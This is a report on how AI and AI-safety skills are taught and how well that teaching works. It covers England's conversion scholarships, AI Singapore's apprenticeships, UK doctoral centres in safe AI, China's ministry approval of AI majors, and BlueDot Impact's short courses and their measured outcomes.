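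A placement rate doesn't measure a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without it. In the first phase in England, 73% of students surveyed were already working before they enrolled, more than half of them in a long-term full-time job. Having a job afterwards doesn't in itself show that the programme helped these students. A better measure is whether they moved into data or AI work that they couldn't have got before.

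The English surveys may also suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. Only about 10% of eligible graduates answered the first-phase survey, and 45% of them had a new job or an offer. If the rate among the other 90% were half that, the rate for all graduates would be about 25%. Up to 900 people could have answered a year later, but only 34 graduates reported an outcome. Of those, 30 were in a new job, about to start one or studying.

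In Singapore, the main problem is selection. Someone who can build a working machine-learning program in five days might well have found an AI job without help, particularly now that demand for AI engineers is so high. If 70% of apprentices would have done so, a placement rate of 90% would mean a gain of 20 percentage points, and each additional AI engineer would cost S$180,000 in stipends alone. If 30% would have done so, the cost would fall to S$60,000. AI Singapore publishes nothing that would show which percentage is closer to the truth.

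Both schemes have the records for a better test. AI Singapore marks every applicant's programming, so it could follow those who narrowly failed, much as Harvard could with its entrance homework. In England, 1,974 eligible people applied for 810 scholarships in 2024–25, and the regulator could find out what the unsuccessful ones did next. It already has a comparison group of students on other courses, but so far it has compared only the students' characteristics, not their jobs. Comparing their jobs would still only compare one master's degree with another, so it couldn't show whether a biology graduate would have done just as well by taking a few months of online courses and applying for a job.

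### Both schemes in 2026

The British government stopped paying for scholarships at the end of the 2024–25 academic year. By then the scheme covered 70 courses at 31 universities and colleges, about a third of all master's courses in AI and data science in England. Most of the courses will continue because they attract enough students to cover their costs, though international demand has weakened. Universities told the evaluators that they would offer very few scholarships of their own, and several doubted that they could keep their intake as diverse. The evaluators' final report, with fuller evidence on jobs, was due in autumn 2026.

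AI Singapore was still recruiting apprentices in May 2026, for either six or nine months. It offered a flat stipend of S$4,000 a month, replacing the earlier range of S$3,500 to S$5,500. The apprenticeship has grown more slowly than planned. In August 2023, its creator counted over 300 apprentices and expected 100 to 150 graduates a year in the near future. Two and a half years later, the ministry put the total at "over 400".

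## Doctoral training in safe AI in the United Kingdom

Since 2019 the British government has also funded doctorates in AI through Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a group of students each year. In an ordinary British doctorate, a student works mostly alone on a thesis under one or two supervisors. Students at a centre also write a thesis, but they take courses as a group, work on problems that companies set, and can get help from more academics.

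UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, decides what a centre must provide. Under its rules for the newest AI centres, each centre admits students to a four-year doctorate in five yearly cohorts, normally of at least ten. The university and any partners need about 20 to 40 experienced supervisors between them, and must run a programme of assessed courses that includes software and data skills. They must also offer every student some experience beyond the thesis, such as time in a company or a laboratory abroad.

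### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

One of the first 16 centres, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, was devoted to safety. King's College London runs it with Imperial College London. They planned to train about 65 students in five cohorts, the first starting in September 2019 (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). The students would work in six areas: verification and testing; logic; planning; argumentation and dialogue; norms and provenance (rules for behaviour, and records of where data came from); and AI that collaborates with people.

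The centre specialises in symbolic AI, which uses explicit facts and rules and which Carnegie Mellon has kept in its degree. Researchers can inspect the rules and sometimes prove that a program will never break them. Both are much harder with a neural network, which has millions of weights instead of rules.

Patrick Henriksen, the centre's first graduate, worked on proofs of this kind for neural networks. As a simple example, suppose a network calculates 2x − y from two sensor readings and sounds an alarm if the result is above 1. The sensors read x = 1 and y = 0.5, so the result is 1.5, but each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6, or 1.2, so the alarm will sound for any error within that limit. In a real network, a program calculates the range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and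 in a large network they can become too wide to prove anything.

Besides the thesis, STAI CDT's *PhD programme* lists technical courses, ethics, responsible innovation, public engagement and entrepreneurship. Students also do a group project and a hackathon with industrial partners, and go on a retreat every year. Some take internships.

King's has not announced the size of the centre's own grant. Times Higher Education reported that the 16 centres would support 1,000 students with £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from industry and £23 million from universities. Split equally, UKRI's money would be about £6.3 million a centre, or £100,000 a student. Industry's would be nearly £5 million a centre, but STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* advertises only "£1m+". The two figures may count help in kind differently. Partners can sponsor a research project or help with the training,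 according to STAI CDT's *Partnerships*, which names no companies.

The centre admitted 14 students in 2022 and 20 in 2023. In a comment on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 article for AI safety researchers, Stephen McAleese wrote that this and similar British centres accept about 10% of applicants.

### A 2019 plan and its last students

The 2023 cohort was the last of the five in the original plan. Its four years end in autumn 2027, when the plan will be more than eight years old. King's published the plan before the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and symbolic AI has not been the main route to more capable systems since.

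The students' research has changed faster than the centre's plan. News items from STAI CDT describe Shuyin Ouyang's work on how much ChatGPT's answers vary and a set of tests by Shahin Honarvar for language models that write code. At the 2024 retreat, two students ran a workshop on language models as decision makers. A doctoral student usually needs only a supervisor's agreement to change direction, so a thesis can be easier to update than a taught degree. The range of supervisors' expertise is harder to change because a centre chooses supervisors for the subject in its bid.

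### Where the graduates went

The centre has published interviews and news about individual graduates, but apparently no full count of the jobs they took. Henriksen passed his final examination in 2023, a little over four years after the first cohort started. He told STAI CDT (2023) that he had joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spin-out working on the robustness of machine learning. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who started in 2020 and finished in 2025, told STAI CDT (2025) that she was studying human oversight of AI at the Alan Turing Institute.

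Six former students, including Jorgensen, spoke at the retreat that STAI CDT (2026) held in July 2026. One had worked in a start-up and another had run a project funded by ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research. The other four had taken postdoctoral jobs, temporary research posts for people who have just finished a doctorate. Of these seven graduates, two went to small companies and five stayed in research, at least at first. The centre picked the speakers, and students at a retreat probably want to hear from researchers, so the full list of graduates' jobs could look quite different.

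### What UKRI learned and what it changed

UKRI does not appear to have published an evaluation of what the first 1,000 students went on to do. The nearest thing is its notes from a July 2022 meeting with the 16 centres (UKRI, 2023). A common complaint was that companies promised support at the start and then didn't provide it, and the centres had no way to hold them to it. Placements were hard to arrange because of disputes over intellectual property and students' reluctance to lose momentum on their theses. England's conversion courses had much the same trouble with employers.

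The taught part caused problems too. Some centres began with a year of courses followed by three years of research, and some students treated the first year as a top-up to their education instead of the start of a doctorate. Other students cared so much about publishing papers that they lost interest in the rest of the training. A few centres replaced lectures with assessed journal clubs, where students discuss new papers. Journal clubs also seem a good way to keep a course current, since the reading list can change every week.

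These are the opinions of people who run the centres, and the meeting took place before anyone had graduated from the King's centre. UKRI announced the next round of AI centres in October 2023, before it could have known much about the results of the first round.

| | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| First students | 2019 | 2024 |
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
| UKRI funding | £100 million | £117 million |
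| Other funding | £101 million | £110 million |
| UKRI funding per centre | £6.3 million | £9.8 million |
| Students | about 1,000 | at least 50 per centre, with exceptions |

If each new centre took only 50 students, the total would be 600. Someone at the 2022 meeting warned that inflation would force student numbers down, and called it "false optimism" to expect universities to cover the difference.

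UKRI asked for centres that apply AI in at least one of seven areas, which included health, defence, farming, and responsible and trustworthy AI. Every centre had to teach responsible research. UKRI ran a separate competition for bids on the mathematical foundations of AI. The centres had asked for more realistic expectations of industry, and UKRI promised in the new rules to judge a partner's involvement by its value to the training rather than its monetary value.

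Existing centres had to compete with new ones on equal terms. UKRI (2023) invited 32 bids to the final stage, including one from King's College London, but King's is not among the 12 winners it announced. King's has since started a doctoral programme, *STaR-AI*, which builds on the old centre and adds supervisors from law and digital humanities. York won with a centre on keeping autonomous systems safe for as long as they are in use. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme solely on AI safety.

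### Is four years too long?

Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive who founded Integral AI, argued that young people who start a PhD are "throwing away" years of their lives because AI is advancing so quickly (interview with Fore, 2026, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*). Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, makes the narrower point that a large model may solve a student's research problem, or make it irrelevant, halfway through the doctorate. He concludes that students should choose problems that will stay relevant, such as evaluation, data and safety, not that they should avoid PhDs.

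Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, objects mainly to finishing a PhD for the sake of it. In 2025 he told the podcast host Wiblin that a PhD is a place to learn and that students should leave as soon as something better comes along.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, makes the most detailed case against doctoral training. It argues that academics outside the AI companies often don't know which safety problems are urgent, so they may spend years on one that hardly matters. They also have less computing power and little access to the inside of the best models. Feedback is slow, since a student may meet a supervisor once a week and wait months to learn whether a journal or conference will take a paper. Employers in this field care more about good work than about degrees. For example, the heads of the interpretability teams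 at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

The same writer concedes that a doctorate is good for developing research taste, because students can try their own ideas and see them fail. This is the main argument of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an older article by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan for people who want to become research leads, who decide what a team should work on. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell within minutes whether it is promising. Over four years, a student could learn from about eight ideas by testing each one alone, or get an expert's opinion on nearly 200 by bringing a new one to each weekly meeting. An engineer who carries out a manager's plans gets much less of this practice.

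Recent graduates describe the same benefit. Richard Willis, who left the King's centre for a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, valued the freedom to explore and gained confidence in his research. But in STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), he said his theoretical work had sometimes felt far from practical use. His new project tests whether AI assistants will consider other people's interests, for instance by leaving an early doctor's appointment free for someone who is sicker.

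Employers seem to want people who can work independently. In *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who leads AI research and writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes a market where it often feels impossible to hire the people you want, while junior applicants face "a bit of a wall". This fits the argument for a doctorate, but it doesn't show that a doctorate is the best way for junior applicants to get hired. Gleave admits that the good record of PhD students may owe a lot to how universities select them.

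The disagreement depends mostly on how soon AI will transform the world. Gleave and his colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so they think a PhD looks unattractive if the transformation comes within five years and much better if it takes ten. Applications add to the wait, since someone who applies in December 2026 will typically start in autumn 2027 and finish a four-year doctorate in 2031. An economist advising doctoral students for MIT Economics (2026) already finds GPT 5.4 Pro substantially better at some kinds of proof. The economist warns that students who don't learn to use such tools fully will be at a major disadvantage even if the models hardly improve, but doesn't feel qualified to say whether anyone should quit.

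Tarifi's argument goes too far, because doctoral students publish research before they graduate, and they can leave early. Whether to start a PhD also depends on the alternative. A person with an offer from a good safety team probably has little reason to turn it down for a PhD. For someone without such an offer, four years of steady funding is hard to find elsewhere, and one reply to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* pointed out that students can still attend fellowships and other training during the doctorate.

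### One student's path

Jazon Szabo studied AI and computer science at Edinburgh, where he did his undergraduate project in machine ethics. In 2019 he joined the first cohort of a new centre in London that matched his interests. In STAI CDT's *Jazon Szabo*, he describes his thesis topic as how AI agents might reason about values as people do, especially when many agents share a set of rules. He presented a paper on it in 2022, had another accepted at a leading conference for 2024, and ran a reading group on AI ethics with Jorgensen.

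He has also completed two research fellowships in technical AI safety, LASR and MATS. In summer 2026 he took a third, at ERA, to study what would make AI alignment politically legitimate and how it could serve authoritarian governments. He teaches BlueDot courses as well, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

Szabo's subject, whose values an AI system should follow, matters more since ChatGPT arrived than it did in 2019, so he is a good example of Bhalgat's advice. But seven years after starting a doctorate, he was on a short placement alongside an Oxford undergraduate. He may have wanted to change topic, or he may have needed contacts and a more current project to get a permanent job. In the second case, the doctorate gave him research experience but not a way into the field.

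### Graduates and supervisors who leave for industry

AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* reports where graduates of Edinburgh's centre for biomedical AI, which recruited from 2019 to 2023, were working as of autumn 2025: 42% were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in health care. These percentages fit a total of just 19 people, so they are a poor guide to the whole country. The academic share probably includes postdoctoral researchers, who may not supervise their own students for years, if ever.

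High pay in industry draws people away from doctoral training. Lambert writes of "crazy compensation figures" in AI, which make it costly to stay in almost any other job. Gleave and his colleagues warn that going from industry back to a PhD means a massive pay cut, so few who leave are likely to return.

Losing a professor does more immediate damage than losing a graduate. If a professor who takes one new doctoral student a year leaves ten years before retirement, the university loses ten doctoral places unless it finds a replacement. An academic who replied to Gleave's article complained that many of the people willing to supervise AI safety theses were leaving for industry. Departures also make it harder to bid for a new centre, since UKRI expects around 20 to 40 supervisors across all the partners in a bid. There may be fewer future supervisors as well, at least in the United States, where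 fewer people are starting doctorates in computing.

People who move to industry can still train researchers. Nanda has mentored 50 researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies, and Barak teaches at Harvard while working at OpenAI. But most mentors in industry take people for a few months at a time and don't teach undergraduates. When a university loses a machine-learning professor, it has to find someone else to teach the introductory course and supervise the doctoral students, and many American departments were already short of staff to teach AI.

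## China's national approval of AI degrees

In China, a university may not advertise a bachelor's degree or admit students to it until the Ministry of Education has registered or approved it. British universities decide for themselves which undergraduate degrees to offer, although UKRI chooses which doctoral centres to fund. China's ministry keeps a national list of majors, which it now updates every year. AI degrees have spread quickly under this system, from 35 universities in the first round of approvals to more than 600 by 2026.

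### How a university gets a new major

The ministry set out the procedure in *普通高等学校本科专业设置管理规定* (2012), its rules on undergraduate majors. Each major on the list has a six-digit code. A T after the code marks a special major, which meets a particular economic or social need. Every newly invented major starts as a special major. A K means the state controls which universities may teach the major, usually because the subject involves national security or a special industry.

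The university's own experts review the proposal first. The university then submits its curriculum, staff list and facilities by 31 July, and the public has a month to comment. The next steps depend on the major.

| Major | What happens next |
|---|---|
| On the list, without a K | The province or ministry that runs the university checks the paperwork, and the Ministry of Education registers the degree |
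| On the list, with a K | The Ministry of Education's expert committee also reviews the application and can refuse it |
| Not yet on the list | Specialists in the subject advise on the major's feasibility and name, and then experts at both levels review it |

Under the rules, results are due by 30 November, but the 2026 list came out in late April. The Ministry of Education (2024) also added a new step in which universities should normally register their plans a year before they apply. A university that registered in summer 2025 would apply in summer 2026, hear the following spring and teach its first students in autumn 2027. This takes more than two years, compared with an average of 18 months at the University of Kansas.

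The ministry has a faster route for subjects it considers urgent, which vice-minister Du Jiangfeng calls a "green channel" in *多所高校密集调整院系专业，未来学科专业如何调整* (Lin, 2026). One subject he names is embodied intelligence, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's application to teach this major, *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2025), is dated 1 November 2025, three months after the deadline in the rules. The university wrote the curriculum for students starting in autumn 2026, ten months later.

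A university needs new permission to change a major's name, length or type of degree. The rules don't require it when a lecturer rewrites a course, so course content can change faster than the list of majors.

### How majors close

A university usually stops admitting students to a major long before withdrawing it. It should normally withdraw the major once it has admitted no one for five years and the last students have left. In July 2026, for example, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics proposed withdrawing four majors that had gone five years without admissions, including applied statistics and logistics management, according to *多所高校撤销管理学专业，管理学专业迎来一轮调整潮* (Lin, 2026).

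Provinces must evaluate a new degree when its first class reaches the final year, and the result determines whether the university may keep admitting students. They can also suspend admissions because of poor teaching or low graduate employment, and several publish warning lists of majors whose graduates struggle to find work.

*普通高等教育学科专业设置调整优化改革方案* (2023), a reform plan from five ministries, called for universities to adjust about 20% of their degree programmes by 2025. *教育部发布2026年本科专业目录* (Ou, 2026) reports official figures showing that over 30% changed between 2021 and 2025, with 10,200 programmes added and 12,200 closed or suspended. (A programme here is one major at one university.) The share changed in a single year passed 10% for the first time in 2026.

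Many of those 12,200 programmes have probably not closed permanently. Beijing News's *大学里最被劝退的专业，它排第一* (2026) counted only 6,729 withdrawals from 2013 to 2024. A university can also help to meet a target for the share of programmes adjusted by replacing one weak degree with another, because every change counts equally.

### From 35 AI degrees to more than 600

The first 35 universities to get permission to teach AI, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, applied in the 2018 round and got it in 2019. The AI major's code has a T but no K, the letter for state-controlled majors, so universities that came later only had to register it. Beijing News found that they added 406 AI programmes in about five years, more than in any other subject.

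*Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026) puts the latest count at over 600, based on ministry data, compared with 78 in the United States. The Chinese figure overstates how much is new, though. At least 90 of China's elite universities have also opened AI schools, and the education research company MyCOS told Zou that these often combine existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation.

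Universities are also adding undergraduate places. Southeast University planned to admit 600 more undergraduates in 2026, spread across AI and other priority subjects, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026). TechNews's *中國大學擴招集中 AI 領域，專家示警水準參差難就業* (2026) reports that the elite universities expect to add over 100,000 undergraduate places within five years.

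### The majors of April 2026

The 2026 list has 883 majors, up from 506 in 2012. Of the 38 new ones, 20 have a K. Zhang (2026), in *今年新增本科专业都有哪些新动向*, names the universities that may teach many of them, including these related to AI:

| New major | Universities |
|---|---|
| Embodied intelligence | nine, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology |
| Brain-computer science and technology | Tianjin, Harbin Institute of Technology |
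| AI for business | University of Science and Technology of China |
| Language intelligence | Harbin Institute of Technology |
| Computational linguistics | East China Normal |
| Data resources and data intelligence | Nankai, Nanjing Agricultural |

Within months, other universities wanted to offer embodied intelligence. Shanghai University of Engineering Science's application, *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2026), is dated 22 August. By then, 111 universities had proposed more than 630 new programmes for the next round, according to Yicai's *Low-Altitude Tech and Engineering Tops Chinese Universities' 2026 New Majors List* (2026). Embodied intelligence has a K in its code, so the ministry can slow its spread in a way it couldn't with the ordinary AI major.

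### What Shanghai Jiao Tong will teach

The new degree takes four years and requires 139 credits.

| Part of the degree | Credits |
|---|---|
| Politics, sport, military training, English and general education | 44 |
| Maths and physics | 30 |
| Practical courses, laboratory work and final project | 28 |
| Robot perception, decision-making, control and hardware | 10 |
| Computing | 9 |
| AI | 5 |
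| Electronics and mechanics | 5 |
| Electives in the subject | 5 |
| Free choice | 3 |

The degree's name is new, but much of its curriculum is traditional. Students take enough credits in maths and physics to satisfy those at Carnegie Mellon who defend teaching foundations, and only five in general AI. They must take an introduction to AI, then choose between deep learning and generative AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and robot planning are also compulsory.

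The newer material is mostly in the practical courses. Shanghai Jiao Tong wants each student to build a robot system and make it more capable every year. A group of academics, researchers and company leaders will review the courses regularly, so that lecturers don't depend on textbooks. These are promises in an application, and nobody has yet taken the degree.

Companies take part in the training at three stages. Students first hear company speakers and visit firms, then work on projects in joint laboratories, and finally can do a graduation project on a problem that a company sets, with an academic as co-supervisor. The university already works with Huawei, Tencent and SenseTime, and it plans to set up training sites with robot makers that have ties to the university, such as AgiBot and Fourier. According to the form, one training site already exists. The equipment list includes robot arms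 and a humanoid robot bought in 2024, as well as four mobile robots from 1999.

### Can universities find the teachers?

In the application, Shanghai Jiao Tong says that Chinese courses in this field change too slowly, that students get too little practice on real robots, and that few teachers know both AI algorithms and robot engineering.

It has enough staff to start its own degree. The form lists 34 full-time teachers, all with doctorates, for 30 new students a year. But 20 of the teachers are 35 or younger, and one in his twenties will help with five courses.

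Less selective universities plan for far more students per teacher. *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表填报说明及注意事项* is another Shanghai university's guide for its departments to filling in the same form for majors already on the list. A new major there needs at least ten teachers, including part-timers, and should normally admit at least 100 students a year. At those minimums, a four-year degree would have 40 students per teacher, compared with fewer than four at Shanghai Jiao Tong. These are not true staffing ratios, because teachers at both universities will have other classes, but they suggest how much the quality of degrees with the same name can vary.

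AI lecturers must also teach students of other subjects. An action plan that five government departments issued in April 2026 calls for a basic AI course across higher education. Ningbo University already requires every major to offer at least one course that combines AI with its own subject. A university that fails its teaching evaluation or lacks basic facilities can't add majors until it has fixed the problem. This rule gives the ministry some protection against the worst outcomes, but the ministry can still approve a degree much faster than anyone can train a professor to teach it.

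### Jobs for the graduates

The first AI majors graduated in 2023, so the ministry could have published job outcomes for several classes by now, but its announcements mostly give the number of programmes. Du said in September 2026 that graduate employment would be an important factor in future decisions about majors.

Zou cites a McKinsey projection that China could be short of up to four million AI professionals by 2030. New degrees could not fill that gap, since even if 600 universities each produced 100 AI graduates a year, they would supply only 240,000 people in four years. Yet TechNews reports warnings that the rush into AI could leave many graduates without jobs. The shortage and graduate unemployment could exist together if companies mainly want people with experience, as American employers seem to.

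Shanghai Jiao Tong's own application offers little evidence of demand. It quotes forecasts of a robot market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its section on employers lists only five jobs a year, two at Huawei and three at a state-backed centre for humanoid robots. Five jobs are enough for the plan, because the university expects the other 25 students in each class to continue their studies. The application will be a poor guide for a university that admits 100 students and expects most to look for work.

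### Is AI safety compulsory?

One of the nine graduation requirements for Shanghai Jiao Tong's AI degree is "value alignment and safety ethics", although the course on safety is optional. Graduates must understand why robots should be safe and controllable, know the relevant standards and laws, and be able to judge a system's effects on jobs, privacy and society. This is broader than what many Western AI degrees require.

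The only course with safety in its title, Embodied Intelligence Ethics and Safety, is one of 15 electives. It is worth three credits, and students need only five credits of electives, so they can skip it and take, for example, medical robots and computer networks instead. Lecturers may cover safety in the practical courses. The compulsory national security course is a general one for all students, and the compulsory ethics course is part of the political curriculum.

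Other universities could copy this choice, because the ministry's 2024 notice asks the university that proposes a new major to write its requirements so that others can use them as a reference, and Shanghai Jiao Tong says it was the first to propose this one. If the ministry wanted every student of embodied intelligence to take a safety course, it could ask for one before approving the next universities that apply to offer the major. Zou's account of the April action plan mentions wider AI teaching and new interdisciplinary programmes, but not a required safety course.

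### For and against central direction

Supporters argue that universities left to themselves build on the departments they already have. An education researcher told Zhang that universities used to start with a discipline and look for problems, but should now start with the country's needs and work out which disciplines to combine. Embodied intelligence is a fair example because it needs people from computing, mechanics and control engineering who would otherwise teach in separate departments.

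Rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, are the favourite example of success. Sina Tech's *从稀土专业到低空经济* (2026), a column that relays a Reuters report, says that at least 11 Chinese universities and technical colleges and more than 40 laboratories train people for that industry. American universities produced just over 200 graduates in mining and metallurgy in 2023. But China built up this training over a long time, for an industry whose basic chemistry hardly changes, and planners have much less time to get AI training right.

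The same column warns that majors close to industry tend to follow fashion. Universities added a record 250 programmes in data science and big data in 2017, and interest has since faded. The University of Jinan's *高教资讯* (2026) attributes a surplus of graduates in software engineering and statistics to blind expansion, but recommends that the government respond with better data and warnings rather than withdraw. A national priority can make such surpluses worse, because hundreds of universities respond to it at once and their graduates enter the job market together.

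Two university presidents object to what the degrees teach. Fang Fuquan of Capital Normal University told Beijing News that AI is a technology, not a science, and that chasing it could leave maths, physics and the humanities short of resources. Jin Li of Fudan pointed out that models change every few months, so universities that train "finished-product" specialists will prepare them for outdated technology. He wants graduates who can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar field.

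Even with the fast route, the first students of embodied intelligence will not graduate until 2030, and most of those at Shanghai Jiao Tong will probably start looking for jobs two or three years later. By then the robots in their first-year laboratory will be long out of date. Their maths and physics should stay useful for longer, but the university could have taught those without a new major.

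## Short courses outside universities: BlueDot Impact and ARENA

A newcomer to AI safety can finish BlueDot Impact's main course in five days. BlueDot can teach it without permission from a ministry or university committee, and can replace a reading overnight. Its free online discussion courses have reached thousands of people a year since 2024. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time bootcamp in London that teaches fewer than 30 people at a time to build, inspect and test language models.

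### From reading groups to 10,000 students

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 with a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a course. According to BlueDot, the important arguments were scattered across the internet, so they started reading groups, and they founded the organisation the following year. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and a total of over 10,000 by 2026. It is unclear whether "trained" means finishing a course or only starting one. The total also includes students of biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks.

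Donors pay for all this. Open Philanthropy (2024), since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of about $5 million over two years. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has now raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants of its own. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. It wants 100,000 people working full time on AI safety by 2030, up from about 2,000 when it set that goal.

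### How a discussion course works

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course, which takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For each unit, participants read and write for three hours, then talk for two hours on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator. More specialised courses follow, including a 30-hour one on technical AI safety.

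Chris Strahle, who leads biosecurity groups, explains in a post for BlueDot Impact how he runs a session. Two days before, he reminds participants to prepare and asks which exercise each has chosen, so that they don't all choose the same one. Participants add notes and questions to a shared document before the call. During the discussion, he raises a virtual hand if somebody has talked for a minute or two, which gives them about 30 seconds to finish. He splits the group into smaller rooms for exercises and visits each with his microphone off.

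He used to let people who hadn't done the reading listen in silence. They still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again, so he now asks them to join another group's session.

The technical course suits this division of labour. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* lists a unit on detecting danger, in which participants choose one of four companies and spend an hour studying how it tests its models. In a group of eight, two people can study each company and explain its methods to the others. Nobody has to write a lecture, and when a company changes its tests, BlueDot only has to change a link.

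The materials are free online, so applicants are competing for a place in a group. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to its governance course. It wanted people who were already applying for jobs, writing or building something. It complained that dozens of applicants in every round gave "apply for fellowships" as their whole plan.

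### Revising the courses and trying other formats

BlueDot revises individual units quickly. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, a local version of the BlueDot course, opened in November 2026 with system cards (the reports companies publish about new models), independent evaluations and a case study from the same year. The BlueDot course has also grown from 25 to 40 hours, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

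Redesigning the whole set of courses took longer. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, and the model's test scores convinced BlueDot's staff that their courses were no longer adequate. According to BlueDot Impact, the staff interviewed more than 50 experts and planned new courses to launch from late 2025 through the following year. That schedule isn't much faster than the 13 months that the University of Kansas's approval steps take on paper. BlueDot had no committee to satisfy, but it still had to decide what to teach and hire someone to teach it. One of the four planned tracks, on defensive engineering, was not among the four courses that BlueDot Impact (2026) listed as running.

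BlueDot Impact has instead put much of its effort into grants and meeting in person. In an early experiment, seven people spent five days in its office trying to find at least one pair of founders for a new organisation. They wrote six project plans, but a week later BlueDot wasn't sure whether it had found a pair. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes a residential programme for 24 people in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Participants read primary sources, debated positions the organisers assigned, and wrote memos about their career options.

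By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly to pay for computing. Many went to people on its project sprint, a course in which participants spend about 30 hours over five weeks on their own piece of research. One project BlueDot published, by Ivan Wiryadi, tested a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to detect conversations where a lot is at stake. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, a language the probe wasn't trained on. Given one high-stakes and one ordinary conversation, the probe ranked the high-stakes one higher 89.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% before translation. The result is small, but it gives employers work they can check, which a certificate of attendance does not.

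BlueDot now offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs. A single grant can cost as much as teaching hundreds of people.

### What became of BlueDot's students

The most detailed evidence on BlueDot's results concerns its 2022 course on AI alignment. BlueDot received 450 applications, offered places to 342 people and spent £440 on each student. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342, or 5%, already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, and found that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

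Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. BlueDot claims only that it helped these people enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered AI safety without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If BlueDot is right about them, this is very good value compared with most schemes that retrain people for AI jobs.

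There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. BlueDot says it kept no reliable record of who came to the sessions in 2022, so some of the 123 may hardly have taken part. Its own staff decided what counted as AI safety work and guessed what people would otherwise have done. The field was growing quickly, so some of the 342 would have found jobs in it anyway. BlueDot could get a rough idea of how many by checking what the 108 applicants it rejected went on to do. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but if a quarter of them were also working on AI safety by 2024, the course would look much less important.

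BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. This claim is much harder to assess than the cohort study because BlueDot gives no method or definition. It might be including people who already had such a role, counting fellowships as roles, or describing only its most recent groups. If the 25% applied to all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people. In October 2026, BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put the whole field at two to three thousand people, so BlueDot must be using a broad definition or counting only some of its graduates.

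The new admissions policy adds the selection problem that affects AI Singapore's placement rate, because it favours people who are already applying for jobs.

### University groups

Many people first study the same material in a student society. BlueDot lets anyone reuse its reading lists, exercises and discussion plans without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and give their version a different name. A student society can therefore run a current course with no budget or staff. BlueDot also asks organisers to report standout participants.

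The best evidence that university groups matter comes from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people about how they got into the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the survey team, reports what respondents named, without prompts, as the four main influences on their careers.

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
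| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| BlueDot's online course, under its earlier name | 5 | 2% |

Many of the university groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that Coefficient Giving found its survey respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have reminded them of projects it funds. The survey also leaves out people who lost interest, and it mostly covers what happened between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT made AI safety a familiar subject.

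The table's 16-to-1 ratio between university groups and online courses probably overstates the difference in their influence. The online course was new, so few of its students would have been far enough into a career to be in the survey. Some groups also taught a version of the course. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group based on it at Harvard's AI safety society. He made most of his close friends there and met Buck Shlegeris, of the non-profit Redwood Research, at one of its retreats. He later got a fellowship at Redwood and has worked there since. Someone like Kaufman would probably tell a survey that the society influenced him, without mentioning the reading list.

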